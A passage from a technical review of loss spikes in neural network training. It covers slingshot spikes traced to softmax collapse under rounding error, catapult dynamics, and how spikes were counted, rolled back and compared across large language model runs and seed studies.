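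In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy usually reached 80% first on pairs with familiar phrases, then 100 to 900 steps later on pairs with unfamiliar phrases, depending on the seed and the grammatical rule. Six of the benchmark's 67 rules met the team's selection criteria, and the pattern held for five of them. Random splits of the same size did not reproduce the delay, but they do not control for word frequency, and familiar phrases probably also contain more common words.

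The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it did not show when any of the rules began to generalize. A few attention heads began to attend more to the word that determines the correct form, and these heads differed from rule to rule. The study did not remove or block these heads, so it is unknown whether they caused the improvement.

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) provides the closest link to a known circuit. The training loss stabilized after 5 billion tokens, but the models learned to copy from context later, after around 38,000 steps at each of three batch sizes. Induction heads developed first in the shallower layers and then in the deeper ones. The similar step count across batch sizes differs from the results of Aoyama and colleagues, who found that induction heads form in fewer steps with larger batches. Both findings could be right if induction heads appear early but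 take much longer to support reliable copying. To test whether the heads' later development causes the delayed improvement in copying, researchers would have to block that development during training and see whether copying still improves.

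## Do loss spikes help a network to generalise?

In some networks that grok, the training loss repeatedly jumps and recovers long after the network has fitted its training data, and accuracy on unseen data often rises at the same time. Research in 2026 traced these jumps, called slingshot spikes, to a rounding error in the calculation of the loss, and on several tasks networks generalised better without the error. For several years before that, slingshot spikes had been the strongest apparent case of a loss spike marking an internal reorganisation.

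A loss spike that coincides with better accuracy may have caused the improvement. The improvement may also have had another cause, and the spike may even have delayed it.

### The slingshot finding

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 97, using Adam without weight decay. The network fitted the training data by about step 300, but its accuracy on unseen equations began to improve only after step 100,000. Between these points, the output layer's weights went through a repeating cycle. They grew rapidly while the loss was very low. Then the loss spiked, the network misclassified some training examples, and the weights stopped growing until the next cycle.

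To see whether anything changed below the output layer, the team measured how far each layer's output vectors $h$ moved in one step, relative to their size:

$$\frac{\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}.$$

These vectors hardly changed while the output weights were growing, but they changed rapidly when the loss spiked, and test accuracy typically jumped at the same time. The same cycle appeared in image classifiers. A transformer trained to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset usually reached its best test accuracy after the spikes had begun, although with some settings it did so before the first one.

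The team then varied $\epsilon$, the constant in the denominator of Adam's formula. Larger values produced fewer spikes and later grokking. At $10^{-5}$ there were no spikes, and the network had still not generalized after 500,000 steps. Thilak and colleagues concluded that, in the absence of regularization such as weight decay, grokking occurs almost exclusively when slingshots begin and does not occur without them. The journal version, *The Slingshot Effect* (2024), repeats this claim.

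However, increasing $\epsilon$ also shrinks the parameter updates. With a learning rate of 0.001, a steady gradient of $10^{-9}$ moves a parameter by about $9\times10^{-5}$ per step if $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, but by only $10^{-7}$ if $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$. The network with the larger $\epsilon$ may have failed to generalise because its parameters had almost stopped changing.

Other experiments in the same paper show that a network can generalise without slingshots. With enough weight decay, the slingshot cycle disappeared and the network reached high test accuracy much sooner, though its loss remained unstable in other ways. Holding the magnitude of the output layer's weights and inputs constant also let the network train stably and reach almost perfect test accuracy on division. Thilak and colleagues suggest that keeping the weights from growing uncontrollably may matter more than the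 spikes.

### Softmax collapse

The explanation for the spikes begins with an error that Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named softmax collapse. It affects examples that the network already gets right with great confidence. The margin $m$ measures this confidence by comparing the logit of the correct answer $t$ with all the others:

$$m=z_t-\log\sum_{j\neq t}e^{z_j}.$$

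The probability of the correct answer is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the gradient with respect to its logit is

$$g_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}-1 .$$

This gradient is negative for any finite margin, so in exact arithmetic training always pushes the correct logit a little higher. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the smallest number above 1 is about $1+10^{-7}$. Once the margin passes about 16, $1+e^{-m}$ rounds to 1, and both the loss and $g_t$ become exactly zero. The gradients for the wrong answers do not vanish, because the computer never adds them to 1 and can store very small numbers accurately.

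Suppose the logits are 9, −9 and −9, and the first answer is correct. The margin is 17.3. The three gradients should be about $-3.05\times10^{-8}$, $1.52\times10^{-8}$ and $1.52\times10^{-8}$, which sum to zero. Standard software returns zero for the first and the right values for the other two, so training keeps lowering the logits of the wrong answers but no longer raises the logit of the correct one.

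Prieto and colleagues found that this error can stop grokking. When they replaced the exponential in softmax with StableMax, a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked on several common tasks without regularization. StableMax removes the numerical error that *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the cause of slingshot spikes, so this result weakens the claim that unregularized networks need slingshots to grok.

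### How the rounding error leads to a spike

Softmax collapse makes the loss zero, so it is not obvious how it could produce a spike. Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop between the output layer and the rest of the network. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the output layer's weight vectors, one for each of $K$ possible answers, and let $\bar h$ be the average of the final vectors that the network computes for its training examples. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for the different answers cancel and $\bar w$ stays where it is under plain gradient descent. After softmax collapse, they no longer cancel. If $r$ is the small total probability that the network gives to wrong answers, each step moves the average by

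$$\Delta\bar w=-\frac{\eta r}{K}\,\bar h .$$

The same missing gradient also makes training push the final vectors in the direction opposite to $\bar w$. The two averages therefore drive each other apart. If $\bar h$ points to the right, $\bar w$ moves to the left, which pushes $\bar h$ further to the right. Both grow exponentially as long as $r$ stays roughly constant. Liu and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation.

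At first the growth does little harm, because it lowers all the logits of an example by about the same amount. But examples with a larger $r$ drift faster, so the final vectors within a class spread out. Eventually some example's margin falls back below the rounding threshold, and the gradient for its correct answer suddenly reappears.

By then, Adam's second moment has decayed to match extremely small gradients. Liu and colleagues measured an average gradient of about $3\times10^{-9}$ before a spike, while a reappearing gradient is at least $1.2\times10^{-7}$. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, the first moment rises to $1.46\times10^{-8}$ and the square root of the second moment to $2.7\times10^{-8}$. The resulting step is

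$$0.001\times\frac{1.46\times10^{-8}}{2.7\times10^{-8}+10^{-8}}\approx 4\times10^{-4}.$$

The measured updates agree with this estimate. They were around $10^{-5}$ before the spike and clustered near $\pm4\times10^{-4}$ when it occurred. Because so many parameters moved so far at once, the network's predictions became almost random.

Two interventions support this explanation. Calculating only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes, even though the network's weights stayed in 32 bits. The spikes also disappeared when the average logit gradient was subtracted from each logit's gradient, which forces the gradients to sum to zero.

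Liu and colleagues trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each, and the loss spiked in all 20 runs. It did not spike in a fifth architecture, ResNet18, because its probability of wrong answers kept falling quickly, which gave the feedback loop too little time to grow.

Rounding errors and the curvature of the loss surface can both cause spikes in the same run. A narrow network trained in 32-bit arithmetic had spikes both early and late in training. With 64-bit arithmetic, the late spikes disappeared but the early ones remained, because they came from curvature.

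### Evidence that slingshots improve generalization

Liu and colleagues attribute the spikes to numerical errors, but they also found that test accuracy on modular division jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They suggest that each spike moves the network out of its current solution and lets training resume from a better one. A numerical error unrelated to the task could improve a network in this way.

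A post on the forum LessWrong, *the slingshot helps with learning*, tests this idea on a different problem. The network receives 40 bits and must output whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones, but the input doesn't indicate which three. Across 100 training runs, the post compares the change in test loss over each slingshot with the change over equally long intervals without one. It also takes the weights from just before a slingshot and moves them in a random direction, by the same distance as the slingshot did. The table gives the median of log(test loss after / test loss before).

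| Interval | Median log ratio |
|---|---|
| Slingshot | −0.438 |
| Random jump of the same size | −0.369 |
| No slingshot | −0.039 |

If the logarithms are natural, test loss fell by about 35% during a slingshot and 4% during an ordinary interval. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between slingshots and random jumps was not. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving the weights a long way in any direction.

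In the same experiment, resetting the optimizer's running averages before each slingshot made the spikes much smaller. That run ended with a clearly higher test loss than the original run from the same seed. The estimated $\lambda$, which measures the solution's complexity in the Bayesian account of phase transitions, also ended higher. This is stronger evidence of causation than the timing alone, but the comparison shows only one seed, and the reset itself disrupts training.

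These slingshots may also have a different origin. The post explains them most fully for networks trained with hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every answer is correct by a large enough margin. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until some answer falls below that margin and a gradient reappears, by which time Adam's second moment has decayed. This explanation doesn't depend on rounding error, and only part of it applies to cross-entropy.

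### Training with corrected cross-entropy

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed softmax collapse without changing the mathematical definition of the loss. They rewrote the gradient of the correct answer as

$$g_t=-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

This formula equals the earlier one in exact arithmetic, but it never subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Even if the denominator rounds to 1, the numerator preserves the small gradient. With logits 9, −9 and −9, the corrected code returns accurate gradients that sum to zero.

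The correction eliminated the slingshot spikes. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks trained with standard cross-entropy averaged 94% test accuracy, compared with 100% for the corrected networks. The corrected networks also grokked sooner in all five seeds. Here the spikes delayed generalization rather than causing it, and they left some networks with lower accuracy.

The difference was larger on a second task, computing $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay. Both versions had the same results until test accuracy reached 61%. Around step 1,250, the standard version hit the rounding threshold, and a single spike cut its accuracy to 23%. The corrected version went on to reach 85%. This experiment used an unusually small $\epsilon$ of $10^{-16}$, so the size of the effect may be different with ordinary settings.

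Barron and colleagues also explain why Adam's usual $\epsilon$ leaves a network exposed to slingshots. With weight decay, margins stop growing at about

$$m^\star\approx\log(1/\epsilon).$$

The gradients shrink in proportion to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. When they fall well below $\epsilon$, Adam's steps become too small to offset weight decay. For $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the steps and the decay balance at a margin of 18.4. This is above the calculated threshold of 16.6 for 32-bit arithmetic, so the network reaches the threshold before it can settle. For $\epsilon=10^{-7}$, they balance at 16.1, and the network settles without spiking. This offers a numerical explanation for why a larger $\epsilon$ removes slingshots.

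A network can still learn poorly after its spikes are removed. When Barron and colleagues tested Liu and colleagues' method of subtracting the average gradient, it eliminated the spikes, but at $\epsilon=10^{-12}$ test accuracy fell to about 49%, compared with nearly 100% with the corrected loss. The subtraction makes the gradients sum to zero but gives the correct answer too small a push, only a third of what it should be in the three-answer example. A method that removes spikes can therefore harm the network for a separate reason, which would make the spikes look useful.

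### Accidental learning-rate decay

The corrected loss still has to be reconciled with the runs in which accuracy rose at each spike. Barron and colleagues argue that those networks benefited from a side effect. The networks in the original slingshot work had no weight decay and used LayerNorm before the output layer. LayerNorm rescales its input vector to a standard size, so doubling the weights that produce it leaves the logits unchanged.

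Larger weights make each later step less effective. A sideways step of length 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees, but turns one of length 20 by only about 0.3 degrees. Each slingshot spike enlarges the weights and so has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Engineers routinely lower the learning rate late in training because smaller steps allow the network to settle.

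On this account, a spike improves accuracy indirectly, and a planned reduction in the learning rate could do the same. The network would still change internally after a spike, but the spike would carry no particular information about that change. A direct test would be to train such a network with corrected cross-entropy, lower the learning rate at the points where the spikes used to occur, and check whether accuracy still rises in steps.

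The explanation doesn't fit the LessWrong experiment well. Its networks had a single hidden layer and were trained using an optimizer with weight decay, and Barron and colleagues found that spikes only do harm in that case. The difference could come from the task, the strength of the weight decay, or a second mechanism behind the spikes in the LessWrong experiment. Training the same networks with the corrected loss would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

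### Why slingshots are rare in ordinary training

Most of these experiments used small datasets and very long training runs, often with all the data in every step. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why slingshots are rare in other settings. Weight decay limits how large the logits can grow. Small batches add noise, so some examples usually remain below the rounding threshold, and the gradients from these examples keep Adam's second moment from decaying too far.

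Softmax collapse can occur without a loss spike. In an image classifier trained with batches of 256, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero after a million steps. The loss never spiked, but the logits grew rapidly. In a language model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Many of these tokens were highly predictable, such as the parts of "example.org".

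More precise arithmetic led to larger logits in that language model, with an average after 100,000 steps of 498 with a 64-bit loss and 183 with a 32-bit loss. Liu and colleagues think that unequal token frequencies already push the average output embedding in one direction and that the rounding error partly opposes this push. Barron and colleagues say the extreme margins in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

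### Catapults

Some spikes change the network for reasons unrelated to rounding. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) studied training that starts with a learning rate somewhat above the stability limit. The loss rises at first, as the theory of overshooting predicts. The network then moves to a flatter region of the loss surface, and the loss falls again instead of diverging. The researchers call this a catapult.

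A model with two parameters is enough to see how it works. Let the output be $f=uv$, let the correct output be zero, and let the loss be $\tfrac12f^2$. Near the minimum, the curvature is approximately $\kappa=u^2+v^2$. One step of gradient descent gives

$$f_{t+1}=(1-\eta\kappa_t+\eta^2f_t^2)\,f_t,$$

$$\kappa_{t+1}=\kappa_t-\eta f_t^2\,(4-\eta\kappa_t).$$

If $\kappa$ lies between $2/\eta$ and $4/\eta$, a small error grows. As it grows, the curvature falls by more at each step, according to the second equation, until $\kappa$ is below $2/\eta$ and the error shrinks. With $\eta=1$, $u=1.6$ and $v=0.1$, the loss rises from 0.013 to 0.116 in four steps, while the curvature falls from 2.57 to 1.84. Two steps later, the loss is below 0.003.

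In a wide network, the output has to grow much larger before the curvature changes. For width $n$, *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) puts the required size at order $\sqrt n$, which the output reaches after order $\log n$ steps.

Catapults have a clearer link to internal change than slingshots do. In lazy training, a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and a linear model diverges above the stability limit. A network that recovers from a catapult must therefore have changed in a way that the linear model cannot. Lewkowycz and colleagues distinguish a lazy phase at low learning rates, a catapult phase at higher ones, and a divergent phase beyond that. For networks with the common ReLU activation, they estimate that the catapult phase extends to about six times the learning rate at which it begins.

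The change can be as simple as one weight shrinking, as in the two-parameter model, and need not involve a new circuit. But the solutions that networks reach this way often generalize well. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports that linear networks could achieve their best generalization in the catapult phase, even when every step used all the training data.

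### Repeated catapults and learned features

A single catapult happens at the start of training. *Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that many later spikes are also catapults when networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch at each step and has no second moment. Each batch has its own stability limit, so a learning rate that is safe for most batches can be too high for one. In three kinds of network, 95–97% of increases in the loss occurred when the learning rate exceeded the limit for the current batch.

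They then separated the error into components that training corrects at different speeds. During a spike, only the fastest component grew, while the rest of the error kept falling almost without interruption. Most of what the network has learned is therefore unaffected, which helps explain why the loss returns to its old level so quickly. A measure of curvature also dropped at each spike.

To test whether catapults improve the features, Zhu and colleagues measured which changes to the input affect the network's output most. For a network $f$ and training inputs $x_i$, they calculated

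$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(x_i)\,\nabla_x f(x_i)^{\top}$$

and compared it with the same matrix for the function that the network was supposed to learn. If the target is $x_1x_2$, for example, a network with good features responds to the first two inputs and ignores the rest. An alignment of 1 means that the two matrices are the same apart from their overall size.

| Batch size | Test loss | Feature alignment |
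|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (all data) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Smaller batches led to more catapults, better features and lower test loss. Batch size also changes other things, such as the amount of noise, so this table alone is weak evidence that catapults caused the improvements. Two further experiments support this explanation. With a learning rate 20 times lower, at which catapults should not occur, batch size made little difference to test performance. When the team used all the data at each training step and triggered several catapults by raising the learning rate, test performance improved as the number of catapults increased.

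These results make it plausible that some spikes help networks learn better features, though raising the learning rate could also help in ways that do not depend on the spike. The benefit also depends on the task. When the target function depended on all directions of the input, catapults did not improve generalisation in the same way, because there were no irrelevant directions for the network to learn to ignore. The experiments used squared error and mostly small networks, so they do not establish that spikes improve features in large language models trained with Adam.

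### Four outcomes with the same trigger

Spikes can have opposite effects even within one small task. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* describes a transformer trained to identify particular items in a sequence, and sorts the spikes in its loss into four types.

| Type | Before the spike | After the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Both losses falling | Both resume their fall |
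| Benign | Training loss very low, test loss high | Test loss falls rapidly |
| Malignant | Both losses low | Training loss keeps falling, test loss levels off |
| Catastrophic | Both losses low | Neither loss recovers |

The curvature along the gradient crossed the stability threshold before all four types of spike, so this crossing does not distinguish helpful spikes from damaging ones. Bai and colleagues leave open what decides the outcome.

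Their examples suggest that a spike's effect depends on the network's condition beforehand. The benign spike occurred in a network that had overfitted its training data, while the malignant and catastrophic ones occurred in networks that already did well on unseen data. This pattern could arise even if a spike moved the weights in no particular direction, because a network that generalises badly has little room to get worse. In the LessWrong experiment, random jumps reduced test loss almost as much as real slingshots did, which is consistent with this explanation.

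## How many loss spikes in large training runs are only noise?

Most of the spikes in the previous section came from small networks, which researchers often trained for far longer than their tasks required. Developers of large language models usually see a spike only once and have to decide quickly whether to ignore it. The records in *K2-Horizon* are useful here because they cover both the spikes in the final models' histories and those on branches the team later discarded.

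Calling a loss spike "noise" can mean that it was a chance fluctuation between batches, or that it was a real disturbance with no lasting effect on the network.

### A rule for counting spikes

The counting rule compares each loss with the recent history of the same run. Let $L_t$ be the loss at step $t$ and $M_t$ the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. The usual fluctuation, $d_t$, is the median distance between the losses in that window and their running medians. The score is then

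$$z_t=\frac{L_t-M_t}{1.4826\,d_t}.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. A score above 5 marks the start of a spike episode.

In the one-step spike described at the start of this report, the loss was 1.07, which was 0.18 above the median of 0.89. The score was about 15, so one unit of fluctuation was about 0.012. At that point in training, any loss above about 0.95 would have started an episode.

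Medians matter because a few earlier spikes would distort an average. Suppose 1% of the steps in a window had a loss of 5 and the rest had a loss of 0.9. The median would hardly move, but the ordinary standard deviation would be about 0.41, so a new spike to 1.07 would be less than half a standard deviation above the mean.

If the loss followed a normal distribution exactly, a score above 5 would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million steps. The final models' pre-training histories contain about 5.5 million steps, so chance would produce about one or two such scores. The team counted 977 episodes. Real losses have extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, but chance fluctuation is still unlikely to explain most of these episodes.

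### Spikes in six training runs

The table gives the counts for pre-training. An episode is kept if it belongs to the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model, and erased if it lies on a branch the team abandoned when it resumed from a checkpoint. The team counted a resumption as a rollback only if it went back more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints. The 375-billion-parameter model trained in two phases with different mixtures of data.

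| Model (parameters) | Steps | Kept episodes | Kept per 100,000 steps | Erased episodes | Erased share | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 11 | 2 | 3% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 20 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 37 | 106 | 21% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 9 | 5 | 5% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 9% | 5 |
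| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 40 | 184 | 69% | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 30 | 38 | 35% | 11 |

The four models in the middle of the table trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. They had between 30 and 403 kept episodes each, yet their loss curves had almost the same shape when the team divided each curve by its final level. This division forces the curves to match only at the end. If each spike had brought a lasting gain or loss in performance, the curves would probably differ more. Models with similar average loss could still differ in the circuits that produce it.

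The 3.7-billion and 36-billion models received identical batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate and weight decay. If difficult batches alone caused the spikes, both models should have spiked at the same steps. Even if all 30 episodes in the larger model matched episodes in the smaller one, about 195 of the smaller model's 225 would have no counterpart. The 7-billion and 32-billion models also shared their batches, and about 300 of the smaller model's 403 episodes cannot have a counterpart in the larger one.

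These are estimates, because one long episode can overlap several short ones, and a difficult batch may push only one model over its threshold. The architectures also differ within each pair. But the comparison makes it unlikely that most spikes were just the average loss on an unusually hard batch.

### The timing of spikes

Many spikes came late in training. In the runs that held the learning rate at its peak, 43% to 67% of all episodes, including erased ones, began in the first 40% of training, compared with the 40% expected if spikes were equally likely at every step. The share was 91% in the 0.9-billion-parameter model, whose learning rate gradually fell. The learning rate also fell during the training of the 70-billion-parameter model in *K2-V2*, and the vast majority of that model's spikes came in the first 40%.

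The team suggests that a high learning rate caused the later spikes. No one has tested this with runs that differ only in learning rate, and the 0.9-billion-parameter model also differed from the others in batch size and vocabulary. The pattern fits poorly with the idea that most spikes mark the formation of basic circuits, because induction heads form early in training and the spikes continued to the end.

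After pre-training, the largest model went through four further stages on more selective data, mostly at a tenth of the peak learning rate. The kept history of these 57,000 steps contains only 12 episodes, ten of which barely crossed the threshold. The last stage had none, yet the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 78.1% to 84.9%, so measured ability can improve substantially without a spike.

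### Replaying the same steps

The most informative failure occurred near the end of the largest model's first phase. Around step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542.

Engineers then restarted the run from an earlier point, step 196,000. This time it passed step 199,538 without a spike, and so did four later resumptions from a checkpoint at step 199,500. If every attempt read the same batches in the same order, the batches could not have caused the failure alone. Something in the saved weights or the optimizer's running averages at the first checkpoint had already made the network vulnerable.

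The deeper rollback didn't stop the instability. The loss soon spiked again near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near step 200,520. The team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, but got past this stretch only after rolling back to step 200,000.

These replays are a natural experiment on whether the model needed the spikes to learn what it did. The final model descends from a branch that passed step 199,538 without spiking, so nothing it had learned by then depended on a spike at that step. The same applies to the wide excursion at step 84,114 described earlier. However, nobody reported comparing the circuits in the abandoned and surviving branches, so it remains possible that the abandoned branch reorganized internally in a way the surviving one did not.

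Google's PaLM team had reported a similar result several years earlier. According to Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, the team trained on the batches around a spike again, starting from different checkpoints, and the spike did not recur. Molybog and colleagues also noted that batches that seemed to cause a spike could be harmless later in training.

The PaLM replays changed the network's state and kept the data the same. The failed *K2-Horizon* restarts kept both the same, and the spike usually returned. Together, they suggest that some spikes require a particular combination of data and network state. The instability can last for thousands of steps, while the batch determines when it shows up in the loss.

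The second phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run also began with a new optimizer state, and it had about a third as many rollbacks per step as the first phase. But the team changed the data mixture at the same time, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

### How a few tokens can raise the average loss

Even a tall spike may involve only a small share of the model's predictions. The 162-million-parameter network described earlier had a loss of 610 on the token "ery", which fell to 12.7 when a comma replaced the preceding word, "Command". Before the replacement, the network gave the unrelated token "ible" a logit of 782. The replacement also reduced the standard deviation of the logits over the whole vocabulary from 122 to 6.9, a typical value for the model when it is not spiking.

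A loss of 12.7 is still high, but "ery" rarely follows a comma. More importantly, the logits returned to their normal range without any change in the weights. The extreme prediction depended on a particular context, and the model could still make ordinary predictions in a slightly different one.

In a batch of 262,144 tokens, the usual size in these experiments, a single token with a loss of 610 adds only 0.002 to the average loss, too little to produce a visible spike. But if 0.2% of the tokens, or about 520, each had a loss of 100, they would add 0.2, slightly more than the one-step spike in the largest *K2-Horizon* model.

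Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that excluding from training the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss was enough to remove the major spikes. But the model then learned more slowly, so the excluded tokens also carried useful information. A run with the same configuration and a different seed did not spike.

These experiments show that the average loss can jump without a general failure of the model's predictions. They don't establish that spikes in larger models are equally concentrated, because they used very high learning rates and normalization layers without an adjustable scale, both of which make such spikes more likely.

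### Narrow and wide spikes

Developers commonly judge a spike by its width. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the Ling Team at the Chinese company Ant Group trained two language models, the larger with 290 billion parameters. Narrow spikes tended to have little effect on performance, while wide ones could harm both stability and performance. The team linked spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, and sometimes to faulty hardware.

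When a wide spike first appeared, the Ling Team's software skipped the update, saved the data and tried the step again. If the spike returned, the software lowered the learning rate for that step. The team says this worked better than leaving spikes alone, but gives no separate measurements of the effects of narrow and wide spikes.

Wide spikes could also disrupt how these models route tokens. Like OLMoE, both models send each token to a few experts, and training has to keep use of the experts balanced. According to *Every FLOP Counts*, a sudden surge in the gradients can upset this balance, and the imbalance then tends to grow. A spike could plausibly cause a lasting internal change this way, although the change would be a routing fault rather than a new ability.

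*K2-V2* used spike width in a similar way. Its monitoring software restarted the run only if the loss stayed above one threshold for a whole window of steps and crossed a higher threshold within that window. The team had observed that wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on other tasks, but it did not publish how often this happened or how much performance dropped.

The monitor for the largest *K2-Horizon* model triggered a restart only after ten consecutive losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. The one-step spike to 1.07 met neither condition. Half of the kept episodes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer, so they were also too short to trigger a restart by themselves.

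Brief spikes can be very tall. The median episode in that phase peaked at a score of about 17, and the largest reached about 950. If one unit of fluctuation was 0.012 throughout, these peaks were roughly 0.2 and 11 above the usual loss. Height and width are therefore separate measures, and the rule engineers use gives more weight to width.

Under this rule, engineers discard many wide spikes and keep most narrow ones, so the final model's history makes spikes look milder than they were during training. The rule also leaves few chances to find out whether a model would have recovered from a wide spike on its own.

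### Checkpoints before and after a spike

A more direct test compares the model just before a spike with the model just after it. Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *BioMatrix* while training two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on text, molecules and proteins. Both models started from existing language models and trained on 304 billion tokens. Their losses spiked several times, mainly in the first half of training, and recovered within a small number of steps without intervention.

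For each prominent spike, the researchers measured the loss on held-out data at checkpoints before and after it. The losses were comparable, and later checkpoints continued to improve. This is better evidence than a recovery in training loss, because Bai and colleagues had found spikes after which the training loss recovered but performance on unseen data stopped improving.

Pei and colleagues interpret the spikes as local disturbances, most likely caused by batches with unusually large gradients. They did not test this explanation and give no figures for the losses before and after each spike. A similar validation loss suggests that the spike did little damage, but they did not examine the models' circuits. The models had already completed one round of training, so many basic circuits were probably in place before the spikes.

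### Fifty runs with different seeds

A set of smaller models is a useful control because most of their training runs had no visible spikes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 language models and combined them with five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with 154 checkpoints saved.

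The runs went through similar stages of learning at similar times across model sizes and seeds. Around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, the models began to score better than chance on several tests. This is close to when Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads form. Probes for grammar, names and topics improved quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off.

Loss spikes appeared in only two runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, so the stages of learning shared across runs did not require a visible spike. But the researchers identified spikes from plots of the loss, which can hide events that last only a few steps.

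The two runs with spikes were also the only accuracy outliers. For each model size, van der Wal and colleagues compared the final accuracy of the ten seeds on four benchmarks and looked for results more than two standard deviations from the mean. If spikes and accuracy were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 45 chance that the two outliers among the ten largest models were also the two runs with spikes, so these spikes were probably connected to a lasting problem.

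The researchers calculated summary statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and spread. A statistical model then assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, numbered 0 to 4. The paper calls the sequence of states a training map. In the eight stable runs with 410 million parameters, the map was a straight line from state 0 to state 4.

The other two runs entered state 2 early and never reached state 3. When the stable runs moved to state 3, the overall size and spread of their weights fell. The two outlier runs instead jumped to state 4 as the spread of their singular values increased. Singular values measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The spread of these values later fell sharply, the runs returned to earlier states, and accuracy dropped.

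The maps began to differ long before accuracy declined, which suggests that the problem developed inside the network before it became visible in the benchmarks. The loss spikes may not have caused the problem, because an existing fault in the weights could have produced both the spikes and the poor accuracy. Only two runs were affected, so it is also hard to know how general the pattern is.

Researchers cannot tell from weight statistics which circuits changed. Van der Wal and colleagues propose comparing the maps with the formation of circuits such as induction heads, and say that establishing a connection may require intervening during training. So far, the two runs show that spikes can accompany a lasting internal change, but in these runs the change made the models worse.

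### What share of spikes is noise?

Few of the *K2-Horizon* spikes are chance fluctuations, because the rule for counting spikes excludes almost all ordinary variation. More of them are noise in the sense that they contributed nothing to the final model.

The team recorded 1,316 episodes across all six models and erased 339 of them (26%). For the largest model, it erased 222 of 376 (59%). The team discarded the weights from those branches, so the erased spikes cannot have affected the released models. For the largest model, at most 41% of the recorded episodes could have affected the released version.

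These percentages are based on recorded episodes, not distinct failures, so if a run spikes, returns to a checkpoint and spikes again at the same step, both episodes count. The repeated restarts near steps 199,500 and 200,500 probably raised the erased total considerably. The erased share also depends on the engineers' decisions, since a team that tolerated more spikes would erase fewer.

The remaining 977 episodes all ended with the loss close to its recent median, but this recovery is not enough to classify them all as noise. The median comes from a moving window, so a small, lasting rise in the loss would eventually become part of the baseline. Recovery of the loss is also weak evidence about what happened to the network's circuits.

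The narrow spikes are the most likely to be harmless noise. If the Ling Team's experience applies to the largest *K2-Horizon* model, at least half of the kept episodes in its first phase had little lasting effect. The *BioMatrix* checkpoints support this view, but the two outlier runs in *PolyPythias* are a reason not to apply it to every spike. None of these results comes from a random sample of spikes, so they cannot be combined into a single rate.

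Researchers could estimate how many spikes are only noise by choosing a random sample of the spikes kept in a run and comparing the same circuits just before and after each one. They would also need to make the same comparison over stretches without spikes, because circuits change during ordinary training too. The *K2-Horizon* team saved checkpoints about every 250 steps, so most spikes would have had one shortly before and after. But the team deleted many of the older checkpoints to save storage and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation.

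## How much internal change does a smooth loss curve hide?

Circuits also change in the long stretches between spikes, when the loss falls slowly and evenly. Some of these changes may be abrupt, but the loss is an average over many tokens, so a sudden improvement on a few of them hardly changes it.

### How sudden drops add up to a smooth average

Suppose a model's text consists of 1,000 equal groups of tokens, each of which needs a different skill. The loss on a group stays at 4 until the model learns the skill, then drops to 2 within a few steps. If the model learns one skill every 10 steps, the average loss falls from 4 to 2 over 10,000 steps in what looks like a straight line. Each drop halves the loss on its own group but lowers the average by only 0.002. The usual fluctuation in the loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model was about 0.012, six times as large.

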